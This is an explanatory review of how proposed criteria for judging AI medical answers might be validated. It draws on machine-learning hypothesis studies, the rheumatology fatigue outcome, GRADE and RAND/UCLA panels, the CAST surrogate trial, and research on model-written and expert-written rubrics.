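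The collarbone attribute came from a classifier that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Higher collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, with the patient lying down, than in X-rays taken with the patient standing.

The panel first reasoned that Black patients should have more bedside X-rays because they are hospitalized more often, but that would have produced the opposite pattern. The team then checked the data and found relatively more White patients among this collection's bedside X-rays, which matches the direction of the attribute. The panel's reasoning was sensible in general but didn't fit this dataset. Experts can usually think of an explanation for a surprising feature, so someone has to check the explanation against the records.

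The records can also contain misleading associations. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is common in older people, lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening program that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

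Lang and colleagues state that their method produces hypotheses and does not establish causes. They did not measure eyelid pallor in a new group of patients and compare it with the patients' blood tests. L'Imperio and colleagues did roughly this kind of check for the tumor feature.

### What makes a judge jail a defendant

The third project has the most careful tests of whether a feature is new. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan studied arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Judges detained about 23% of defendants.

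An algorithm that saw only the defendant's mug shot predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.625. One that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, the face accounts for

$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5}\approx 45\%$$

of what the algorithm could predict. By another measure, based on $R^2$, the share is about 27%.

To learn what in the face mattered, researchers used a generator to alter synthetic mug shots until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. They then paid 54 members of the public to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance. They did not name the differences themselves because researchers may see whatever they already have in mind, as people do with inkblots. With feedback, participants' accuracy rose from near chance to 67%. Nearly 40% of them then described a difference in how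 well-groomed the defendant looked.

A separate group of 343 people rated more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming. Their ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions and with judges' actual decisions. A named feature needs this check before it becomes a criterion. When the search was repeated with faces matched on grooming, about 22% of participants named a second difference, how heavy or full the face was.

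Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants were both more likely to go free. A one-standard-deviation increase in grooming lowered the detention rate by 2.0 percentage points, and the same increase in heavy-facedness lowered it by 2.8 points. The evidence for heavy faces is stronger. Controlling for demographics, other facial traits and lay people's guesses barely changed the effect of heavy faces, but it reduced the effect of grooming by about half, to a level no longer significant at 5%.

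The team also set aside 19,009 arrests and did not touch them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings held up on these arrests. Researchers who check the same held-out data many times while writing gradually fit their conclusions to it, and a set left untouched until acceptance protects against this. The new cases still came from the same county, so they are weak evidence about judges elsewhere.

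### Was it really new?

Ludwig and Mullainathan first compared the algorithm's predictions with what researchers already knew. They measured age, gender, race, skin tone and four traits from psychology (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness), though no list of known factors is complete.

They therefore asked lay people to look at pairs of real mug shots and guess which defendant the judge had detained. The pairs matched on gender, race and age, and participants earned money for correct guesses. A guess can draw on anything a person notices, including tacit knowledge. Participants were right only 51.4% of the time. Together, their guesses and all the measured traits explained 22% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, and controlling for both only slightly reduced the algorithm's power to predict judges' decisions.

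Lay people rarely see judges at work, so the researchers also asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked what judges base their decisions on, the staff mentioned no aspect of appearance except race. After they looked at pairs of mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The staff were much better than lay people at guessing who had been detained. Their guesses had an $R^2$ of 0.0165, about the same as the algorithm's 0.0166 on those cases. Combining the two gave an $R^2$ of 0.0338, about the sum of the two, whereas it would have added little if both had relied on the same information. The staff seem to have known something about judges' reactions to faces that was different from what the algorithm had detected.

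Developers could test a proposed criterion for medical answers in the same way, by checking whether it predicts what happens to patients better than physicians' blind choices between answers do. But the study of judges had only 15 practitioners and 360 guesses, and none of the practitioners was a judge.

### Do the features say anything about risk?

A feature that predicts judges' decisions could still be useful if it also predicted which defendants would be rearrested. The paper tested this for the algorithm's overall prediction from the mug shot, but not for grooming and heavy faces separately.

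A one-unit increase in the mug-shot prediction went with an increase of 0.6963 in the detention rate. A one-unit increase in predicted rearrest risk went with an increase of 0.6103. If judges were using the face only as a sign of risk, a one-unit increase in the mug-shot prediction would have to go with an increase in rearrest of

$$\frac{0.6963}{0.6103}\approx 1.14.$$

Among released defendants, the actual increase was 0.61. A defendant's face carries some information about rearrest, but only about half as much as needed to explain how judges respond to it.

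Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been arrested again if released. The authors therefore calculated how strong the relationship, $A$, would have to be among them to close the gap:

$$0.767\times 0.6127+0.233\times A=1.141,\qquad A\approx 2.88.$$

That is nearly five times as strong as among released defendants. It would mean that rearrest risk differs by 59 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of mug-shot predictions, compared with 7.8 points between people arrested for felonies and people arrested for lesser crimes. The paper tentatively concludes that judges are making errors. Rearrest is an imperfect measure, because police officers may also react to faces when they decide whom to arrest.

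In rubric terms, this looks like a rater habit. The two features are new, people can recognize them, and they predict decisions in held-out cases. A rubric built from judges' decisions could include "the defendant is well-groomed" as a criterion, and that criterion would pass most of the statistical tests for the wrong reason.

"Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation" tested whether confounders explained the link between judges' decisions and two features, how well-groomed and how heavy-faced a defendant looked. Both features still predicted judges' decisions after controlling for drug arrests and for ratings of defendants' apparent mental health and social status. In an experiment, lay people played the judge, and each defendant's charge, criminal record and face were randomly varied. Participants more often jailed defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced.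 This supports a causal effect, but the participants weren't judges and no real defendant's freedom depended on their choices. The paper suggests that a field experiment in real courts would be needed to settle the question.

### Which steps each project took

| Step | Tumor adipose feature | Pale eyelids | Grooming and heavy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method recovers known signals | Yes, tumor depth and spread | Yes, on several other tasks | Yes, the age of a face |
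| New people can recognize the feature | Yes, two pathologists | Not tested | Yes, 343 raters |
| The feature holds up in new cases | Yes, in another country | Not tested | Yes, in the same county |
| The feature predicts an outcome that matters | Yes, survival | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Researchers checked likely confounders | Yes, including tumor depth | Listed but not tested | Yes, several |
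| An experiment changed only the feature | No | Yes, but measured only the classifier | Yes, with lay people |

How serious a gap is depends on how people will use the feature. Doctors can use the tumor adipose feature to identify high-risk patients even if it doesn't cause deaths, and scoring a tumor doesn't change its appearance. A criterion used to train a model has to meet a stricter standard. Training will change the model's answers to satisfy the criterion, so the criterion is useful only if those changes themselves help patients.

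Only the tumor feature passed a test against an outcome patients care about. That test was possible because hospital archives held both the slides and the dates of death. A developer testing the ibuprofen criterion will usually have the answers but no record of what the patients did next.

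## How does medicine test an outcome its experts had left out?

Many things that matter to patients go unrecorded unless someone has already decided to measure them. Rheumatologists ran into this problem with fatigue.

In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks the joints. Specialists agreed on seven core outcomes so that trials of treatments could be compared. *Longitudinal effects of affective distress on disease outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis* lists them: the number of tender joints, the number of swollen joints, pain, physical disability, blood tests for inflammation, and overall ratings by the patient and by the doctor. OMERACT helped develop this list. Tugwell, Boers and colleagues (2007), in *OMERACT*, describe it as an informal international network, founded in 1992, that holds a conference on measurement in rheumatology every two years.

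Fatigue was not on the list, although it is one of the most common symptoms of the disease. Estimates of how many patients have it range from 42% to 90%, according to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*. Kirwan and Hewlett (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, report that participants in the meetings that set the core outcomes considered many candidates but never mentioned fatigue. So the experts seem to have overlooked fatigue rather than rejected it.

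### How fatigue came up

The omission came to light after OMERACT invited patients to a workshop in 2002. Eleven patients from seven countries joined 46 other participants, and also held an unscheduled meeting of their own. The workshop made clear that well-being, fatigue and disturbed sleep mattered to at least some patients.

Eleven people at a conference are a small and unusual sample, but other evidence supported their view. Researchers held focus groups at five centers in the UK, with six to nine patients in each. They asked which treatment outcomes were important, what made patients satisfied or dissatisfied, and how patients decided that a treatment was working. None of these questions mentioned fatigue, yet patients consistently brought it up and distinguished it from ordinary tiredness. Four Swedish groups gave similar answers. In a questionnaire sent to 323 patients, fatigue and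 well-being ranked behind only pain and independence, and ahead of the joint symptoms that make up two of the seven core outcomes.

In an Irish study, researchers asked 58 women with the disease to rate the importance of various symptoms, and pain came first. Fatigue was not among the options. Four years later the researchers added it, and the women now chose it over pain as the symptom they most wanted to improve. Their illness may have changed in four years, so the new option may not explain the whole shift. But the first questionnaire could not have shown that fatigue mattered, however many women had filled it in.

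At the 2004 conference, 95% of delegates agreed that fatigue is an important symptom of rheumatoid arthritis. All agreed that measures of fatigue should be validated for this disease, and 86% agreed that fatigue might deserve consideration for the core set after further work. Kirwan and Hewlett say that nobody yet had evidence that the available questionnaires worked in these patients.

### Truth, discrimination and feasibility

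OMERACT assesses a proposed measure with a filter that has three parts, truth, discrimination and feasibility (Kirwan, Newman and colleagues, 2009, *Patient Perspective on Outcomes in Rheumatology*). Truth means that the measure captures what it is supposed to. Discrimination means that scores stay about the same when the patient's condition is stable and change when it changes. Feasibility covers practical matters such as the time, cost and effort of using the measure.

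The filter applies to a particular questionnaire, not to fatigue in general. A bad questionnaire can fail even if fatigue matters a great deal.

A systematic review found that researchers had used 23 scales to measure fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis across 71 clinical studies. Most of the scales had little or no evidence of validity, and only six had enough to pass the filter. Even some of those six had weaknesses. A "vitality" scale from a general health survey may measure something other than fatigue, and the visual analog scale, on which patients mark a point along a line, probably needed a standard format.

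*Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) describes the evidence on discrimination given to the 2006 conference. In one study, 15 patients filled in the same fatigue questionnaire twice, a week apart, with no change in treatment. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. In another study, 12 patients rated their fatigue on a numerical scale twice before starting a new drug, and the correlation was only 0.65.

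The organizers cited eight published studies in which fatigue changed after treatment, as evidence that fatigue scores can detect change. They also presented unpublished effect sizes (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes). Among 49 patients who took drugs that block an inflammatory protein called TNF, the effect size was 0.92 for fatigue, 1.37 for pain and 0.82 for disability. Fatigue responded about as clearly as disability, which was already in the core set. These figures compare patients before and after treatment, so they don't show how much of the improvement the drugs caused.

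### What fatigue added to the core set

Kirwan and colleagues checked whether fatigue merely rose and fell with pain and swollen joints. They tried to predict the change in fatigue during a study from the changes in all the other outcomes.

They set out in advance how to interpret the result. If the other outcomes explained more than about 90% of the variation in fatigue, measuring fatigue would add almost nothing. If the other outcomes explained almost none of it, fatigue might not be part of the disease. About 25% to 50% would suggest that fatigue overlapped with the other outcomes but also added information.

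The team then repeated the calculation for every outcome and reported each one's share of the total unexplained variation:

$$U_j=100\times\frac{1-R_j^2}{\sum_k\left(1-R_k^2\right)},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the proportion of variation in outcome $j$ that the other outcomes explain. The shares in each study add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Dublin (53 patients) | Bristol (24 patients) | North America (1,043 patients) |
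|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Tender joints | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Swollen joints | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Pain | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Disability | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Blood test for inflammation | 8% | not included | 26% |
| Patient's overall rating | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Doctor's overall rating | not included | 6% | 11% |

Fatigue had the largest share in the two small studies. In the large study, its share was about 12.5%, which is what each of the eight outcomes would have if the shares were equal. Fatigue was therefore no more redundant than the outcomes experts had already chosen. Pain, which nobody proposed to drop, had a smaller share than fatigue in all three studies.

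But this test has a serious weakness, because unexplained variation includes noise. If someone had added a column of random numbers to the data, the other outcomes would have explained almost none of it, and it would have received the largest share. Fatigue scores are certainly noisy, since a correlation of 0.65 between two ratings suggests that about a third of the variation in a single rating is random. The analysis also differs from incremental validity as defined earlier, because it uses no reference standard. It can show that fatigue isn't a copy of the other outcomes, but only the other evidence, including what patients said, suggests that the extra variation is worth measuring.

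At the 2006 conference, 89% of delegates voted that studies of rheumatoid arthritis should measure fatigue whenever possible, in addition to the core set. In the same session, 90% supported more research to find the best instrument. The delegates were willing to start with merely adequate scales while others improved them.

The recommendation put fatigue alongside the seven core outcomes but did not make it an eighth. *Assessing fatigue in women over 50 years with rheumatoid arthritis* notes that there is still no clear recommendation on whether doctors should assess fatigue systematically in ordinary care.

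It was also unclear what the patients' outcomes measured. The 2009 position paper suggested three possibilities. Patients and doctors might be describing the same disease in different ways. Patients might be describing their health more broadly, including problems that arthritis does not cause. Or they might be less interested in the disease process than in its effects on their lives, such as bad sleep or unpredictable flare-ups. The answer affects which treatments look useful. Educational programs, for example, had shown little lasting effect on the clinical measures used to test drugs, but they might help patients in ways those measures don't capture.

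### Rating importance under GRADE

OMERACT decides what trials should measure. Guideline panels make a related decision about which outcomes should count in a recommendation. Many use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and turning it into advice.

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes a process in which a panel first defines the patients, the treatments to compare and all the outcomes important to patients. The panel then rates each outcome on a nine-point scale, where 7 to 9 means critical to the decision, 4 to 6 means important but not critical, and 1 to 3 means of limited importance. Reviewers collect the evidence on each outcome and rate the quality of that evidence separately for each one. After seeing the evidence, the panel can revise which outcomes it considers critical.

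Some panels also decide how large a difference has to be before it matters. The *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, for achalasia, a disorder of the esophagus, asks panelists to imagine that deaths within 30 days were the only outcome and to say how many patients in 1,000 would have to be affected for the difference to be important. The options include 5, 10, 50 and 100. A developer could ask physicians a similar question about the ibuprofen criterion: if naming a deciding fact makes every answer longer, how many more patients in 1,000 would have to mention their kidney disease to make that worthwhile?

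A GRADE rating records how much an outcome matters, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the outcome or that a treatment improves it. The panel for the *European Guideline on Pre‐Operative Prevention of Surgical Site Infections Following Digestive Surgery* chose six critical outcomes: four infection rates, mortality and quality of life. None of the studies in the review had reported quality of life, so the panel had to leave it out when making recommendations. If trials of arthritis drugs had never measured fatigue, panels would have had to leave it out too, even if every member thought it critical.

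### Rating validity with the RAND/UCLA method

Researchers developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which also uses a nine-point scale, to judge when a medical procedure is worth its risks. On a sample form in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, panelists rate two treatments for blocked heart arteries. They rate each treatment separately for many kinds of patient, depending on which arteries are blocked and how well the heart pumps.

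Panelists usually receive a review of the evidence, rate each case on their own, discuss their ratings and then rate again. They don't have to reach consensus. A median rating of 7 to 9 counts as appropriate, 4 to 6 as uncertain and 1 to 3 as inappropriate, unless the panel disagrees too much. Researchers also use this procedure to rate whether a measure of health care quality is valid.

The rule about disagreement can change the result. Suppose nine physicians rate the validity of the ibuprofen criterion as follows:

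$$2,\;3,\;3,\;7,\;7,\;8,\;8,\;8,\;9.$$

The median of 7 would normally make the criterion valid. But for a panel of this size, three or more ratings at each end of the scale count as disagreement, so the result is "uncertain". A panel whose ratings all fell between 6 and 8 could have the same median and accept the criterion. The split is useful to know about because the three low ratings may come from physicians thinking of emergencies.

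### Measures that were already in use

Experts' existing lists don't always do well when checked. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a professional society of internists, reviewed 86 measures that Medicare, the US public insurance program, used to assess doctors. ACP (2018) rated 32 of them valid (37%), 30 not valid (35%) and 24 of uncertain validity (28%). ACP announced that most were not valid, which is true only if the uncertain ones are counted as not valid.

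Of the 30 measures rated not valid, 19 lacked sufficient evidence. Another common fault was excluding too few patients, so doctors lost credit for withholding care from people who might not benefit. The ibuprofen criterion would have this fault if a judge model applied it to questions about splinters.

ACP's *Performance Measure Review* describes ratings in five domains on a nine-point scale, covering whether a measure has evidence behind it, is methodologically sound and is clinically meaningful. ACP also found that leading US organizations disagreed about which measures were valid. The ratings are physicians' judgments of measures that grade physicians, so they may be biased toward harshness. Even so, the review suggests that being on an official list is weak evidence that a criterion is good, so it would be odd to demand outcome data for every new criterion while assuming that the old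 ones are sound.

### When a surrogate misleads

Researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for it. A surrogate can predict the real outcome very well and still be a bad target for treatment.

The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed these heartbeats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The CAST investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those in whom they suppressed the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo.

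Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo:

$$\frac{63}{755}\approx 8.3\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{26}{743}\approx 3.5\%.$$

The drugs made the heartbeat more regular, as doctors wanted, but more than doubled the death rate. No one could have discovered this by studying the link between irregular heartbeats and death, because the link was real. The investigators had to change the surrogate, in this case the heartbeat, and count deaths.

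In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice had set out what a valid surrogate requires. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. His conditions are usually given as four:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: $P(S\mid Z)\ne P(S)$.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome: $P(T\mid Z)\ne P(T)$.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome: $P(T\mid S)\ne P(T)$.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome: $P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$.

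In CAST, the first three conditions held and the fourth failed. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing irregular beats, they should have reduced deaths. But they also did harm in another way, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms.

The fourth condition is also the hardest to check. Checking it requires data on the true outcome, which researchers hoped to avoid collecting. A study that detects no further effect of the treatment may just be too small to detect one. Because the condition concerns a particular treatment, a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another.

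A criterion for medical answers is a surrogate in this sense. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to name the fact that would change its advice. The instruction is $Z$, the judge model's verdict on the criterion is $S$, and whether the patient avoids harm is $T$. Evidence that patients tend to do better when answers name such a fact supports only the third condition. The fourth could still fail if the instruction made the chatbot so wordy that patients stopped reading before they reached the dose.

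A surrogate can also fail because it relates differently to the outcome in different groups of patients. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation*, Chehab, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a surrogate for how much care the patient needed. Black patients typically had lower costs than White patients because of inequities in the health system, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less in need of help even when they were sicker.

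### Proposals from language models

Guideline developers have begun to ask language models for suggestions, so we can see what happens to a proposal the experts had not thought of. One well-documented case is ARIA, a set of international guidelines on allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar nasal allergies).

*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* (2024) reports two ways of finding questions for these guidelines to answer. In the first, researchers collected 3,975 popular web searches about the condition and extracted 37 questions from them. The panel had not posed 22 of these, and it later prioritized two of the 22. In the second, a language model proposed questions in the role of a patient or clinician. Of the 22 relevant questions it produced, 11 were new to the panel, which prioritized four of them. Six of the 39 questions the panel chose were therefore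 ones it had not originally posed.

*Methodology for the Development of the Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma Guidelines* (Bousquet, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel decided. Its members, who included patients, doctors and pharmacists, rated 89 questions from 1 to 9. To pass, a question needed a mean rating of at least 6.3 or a median of at least 7. The model's four questions that passed were about eye drops compared with antihistamine tablets for eye symptoms, screening for sinusitis, screening for triggers such as pollutants, and the use of devices such as smart watches. Those that failed included questions about telemedicine, psychological support and screening for sleep problems.

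The panel accepted 4 of the model's 11 new questions (36%), not far below the 44% it accepted overall. The vote measured only whether members thought a question was worth answering. Nobody tested whether guidelines that answered the four accepted questions served patients better, or whether the seven rejected questions would have mattered more.

The ARIA team also asked a model to suggest outcomes, which are closer to criteria than questions are. The panel rated 28 outcomes from sources including the guideline's co-chairs, panel members, the model and a review of patients' values. The five highest-rated outcomes were nasal symptoms, quality of life, eye symptoms, total symptoms and serious side effects. The team added side effects of any kind to give harms more weight. Bousquet and colleagues' account of the vote doesn't separate the model's suggestions from the others, so readers can't tell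 whether the model contributed any outcome that the experts had missed.

A third project had a much lower acceptance rate. *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for guideline developers who use AI. In February 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT propose items for each of the 18 steps of an existing checklist. It proposed 149. The working group removed 117, changed 19 and kept 13 as they were. People then added 17 more, for a total of 49.

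Most of the rejected items were based on a misreading of the task. Some concerned guidelines for using AI in health care, but the team wanted advice on using AI to write guidelines. On the step about choosing outcomes, the group deleted eight of the model's nine items and added four that the model had missed, so a model's list can have gaps too. The team used one prompt and a model that is now old, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of what current models would propose.

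A member of the ARIA steering group tested the checklist by applying it to the ARIA guidelines after most of the work was done. ARIA had met 14 items and missed 11, and another 18 did not apply. The test led to small wording changes in four items. Marques‐Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers and several guidelines would have made a stronger test. They have not yet shown that using the checklist leads to better guidelines.

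Other work gives the model a more limited role. Mara and Rybak (2026), in *Leveraging large language models in patient-reported outcome measure development*, propose using models to help draft and refine patient questionnaires, which would then go through the usual statistical testing. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that divides the work of writing guidelines between a language model and human experts. Much research on automating guidelines concerns tasks with known answers, such as literature searches and data extraction. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* tabulates accuracy on these two tasks. A study protocol, *Exploring artificial intelligence applications in core outcome set*, describes the evidence on using AI to choose core outcomes as fragmented.

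None of these publications reports validating a model's proposal that was missing from the experts' list. In the ARIA and checklist projects, a panel or working group accepted, changed or rejected new proposals. Fatigue was at about that stage in 2004, when delegates agreed that it was important and asked for evidence that it could be measured.

### How far the comparison with fatigue goes

The fatigue case gives developers some reason to take unlisted criteria seriously. Experienced specialists had missed a symptom that many of their patients had, and they changed their minds within a few years of hearing about it. Their procedure also transfers fairly well. A developer can ask whether the ibuprofen criterion matters, whether judge models apply it consistently, and whether its verdicts just repeat those of the existing criteria. If a criterion passes, the developer can report it as an extra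 score beside the old rubric before counting it toward the total.

But the patients who proposed fatigue had experienced it themselves. When a patient says that exhaustion stops them from working or seeing friends, that is evidence that fatigue matters, whatever the correlations are. *Classification and Outcome Measures for Psoriatic Arthritis* says that a measure can't meet the truth or feasibility part of OMERACT's filter without patients' experience of the disease. A language model that proposes the criterion "says which fact about the patient would change the advice" has no experience of being a patient, such as taking ibuprofen with failing kidneys. It may have learned from people who have, but we can't tell from its proposal.

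Agreement among a model's answers is also weaker evidence than agreement among patients. Patients in Britain and Sweden raised fatigue in separate groups, in response to open questions, and each drew on their own experience of illness. If one model proposes the same criterion in ten separate runs, all ten proposals come from the same training.

The other difference is that less fatigue is a benefit in itself. Researchers had to show that they could measure fatigue, but not that reducing it led to something else patients wanted. Naming a deciding fact is only a means of preventing harm or helping someone choose. The ibuprofen criterion therefore needs evidence that naming the fact does one of these, which makes it more like the irregular heartbeats in CAST.

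Developers can partly make up for this by asking people with kidney disease to describe advice that helped or failed them, without mentioning the criterion, and seeing whether they mention missing warnings. But patients can't report a danger they never learned about, so someone would still have to check what they took and what happened to their kidneys.

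## Can domain experts validate criteria they would not have written?

A developer who can't wait for outcome data will usually ask experts whether a proposed criterion is good. But the experts left this criterion off their own list, so it is unclear what their approval or rejection means. It is also unclear whether models propose enough new criteria to be worth an expert's time.

### What models add to experts' lists

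*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and five language models. The criteria were for judging answers to requests such as breakfast advice or a hint for an algebra problem. All of the participants and models first wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three AI-written answers and revised or added to their criteria.

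One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and for protein. A model's criterion for the same request required only a detailed assessment of the added sugar. Applying the dietitian's criterion requires no knowledge of nutrition, but to apply the other, a judge model has to determine what a good assessment would contain. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the models' criteria were more generic than the other groups' and mostly mirrored the request.

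Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.2 criteria about tailoring advice to the person, and the models wrote 2.4. The dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions, but the models wrote none, even after reading the answers. So the models' criteria covered whether advice fit the patient, but not whether the answer tried to learn more about the patient.

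The models' criteria covered a few topics that the experts' did not. In mathematics, only the models wrote criteria about personalization, and before reading the answers they wrote an average of one criterion about teacher support, while the teachers wrote none. Nobody asked the teachers whether they would accept these additions. The researchers, not other dietitians or teachers, decided which criteria were generic. They also did not test whose criteria produced better scores.

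The criteria also date from August 2024 and came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with deliberately minimal instructions. Newer models seem somewhat better. Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit answers to HealthBench questions until they met every criterion in a generated rubric. When Opus-5 wrote the rubrics, the edited answers also met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. With rubrics from two other recent models, the gain was not clearly above zero.

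Editing answers to fail every generated criterion had a much larger effect. The edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. This is partly because an answer that fails every generated criterion is bad in most respects. But the same pattern appeared when the model edited for one criterion at a time, which suggests that models and physicians agree on the basics that a decent answer already covers and differ on what it still lacks. Those differences would include quality dimensions the physicians hadn't listed and many useless criteria, but no expert reviewed them to separate the two.

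Better procedures may help as much as better models. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, still describe the criteria a model writes from a plain request as too shallow to separate strong answers from weak ones. In one step of their method, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, a reviewing model that sees only the task and the answer lists what is missing, and another call turns the omissions into new criteria. This imitates how the experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study reacted to what an answer left out, which the 2024 models failed to do. The finished rubrics' rankings of answers matched those from experts' rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. But a good criterion that the experts' rubrics lack does not count in the finished rubrics' favor in that comparison.

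### Experts' lists change when they see the work

An expert's first list of criteria is a weak baseline for deciding what is missing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models set up checks for a simple task, picking out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria once they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had marked an output as bad if any entity in it was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

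Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People may be learning what they want, since the original rule about proper nouns may have been too strict. They may also be lowering their standard to what the model can do.

The dietitians' lists drifted too. Before reading the answers, they wrote no criteria about visual formatting or whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterward, they added an average of 4.2 criteria about ease of understanding and 1.4 about formatting. In both fields, the experts, lay people and models converged on features visible in the answers, such as headings, bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting to the three answers that everyone read.

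If physicians write a rubric before reading any answers, they may omit a criterion such as "says which fact about the patient would change the advice" only because they have not yet seen an answer that fails to do it. But their revised list depends on which answers they read. A fairer baseline is a list that physicians revise after reading good and bad answers from several chatbots, and a criterion should count as unlisted only if it is missing from both the original and revised lists.

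Drift also makes it hard to tell whether people recognize suggested criteria as their own standards or simply accept reasonable ones. Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. But six had asked for suggestions before writing any criteria themselves, and nobody had recorded what the participants wanted beforehand.

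### What the experts in each project judged

Several projects report that experts validated their criteria or scores, but the experts did different tasks. They may have judged the criterion itself, applied it to a piece of work, or given scores that researchers then compared with a model's.

For PRBench, a finance and law benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues asked specialists to judge criteria for tasks they had not written. The specialists agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they judged and gave a short reason for each verdict. If that rate held for all 19,356 criteria, they would have disputed about 1,200.

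But the experts were reviewing criteria written by other experts, presumably the kind they would have written themselves. Agreement could be much lower for criteria from a model. The working group that reviewed ChatGPT's checklist for guideline developers rejected most of the items. The PRBench experts also cast a single vote on whether a criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, so a "disagree" could mean that it was false or just badly worded. Only the written reason would show which.

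*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which experts reviewed criteria they had not written. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, found these criteria too generic, and invited teaching consultants to improve them in three 90-minute workshops, each with two consultants.

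The consultants mostly made minor edits, clarifying wording and adjusting scales but not restructuring anything. One reason was that they could not change a criterion and immediately see how the judge model's scores changed. Another was that they kept slipping into judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One consultant said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Another consultant wanted to see the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with experience. Starting from a finished draft may also have discouraged larger changes, though the study did not test this.

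The team then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers with the finished criteria. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring because they believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would score. By then, nobody was checking the criteria against experts' independent judgment. The developers also treated a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer met it, which is reasonable for comparing two models but could discard a basic safety requirement.

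*Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, by Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri at Amazon, used a language model to turn experts' comments on training materials into scoring guides, such as one for how realistic a workplace scenario is. A judge model and a panel of learning-design experts then scored the same 13 samples, and the experts did not see the automated scores.

The automated scores had a correlation of 0.31 with 60 expert ratings, so they accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in those ratings. Choma and colleagues call the agreement promising, which seems generous. The guides could be wrong, the judge model could be misapplying them, or the experts could disagree among themselves, so it is hard to know what to fix. Nobody asked the experts whether the guides described good training materials.

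High agreement on total scores can also hide problems with individual criteria, because disagreements on separate criteria can cancel out in the total. For *iRULER* (2026), a tool that helps people write rubrics and revise essays, two writing tutors scored essays that a model had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tutors and the model reached 0.88 on the total score but only 0.53 to 0.73 on the separate criteria.

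| Project | Who wrote the criteria | What experts judged |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Other experts | Each criterion |
| Teaching chatbot | Developers | The draft criteria, then briefly the chatbot's answers |
| Amazon | A model, from experts' comments | Training materials, for comparison with a model's scores |
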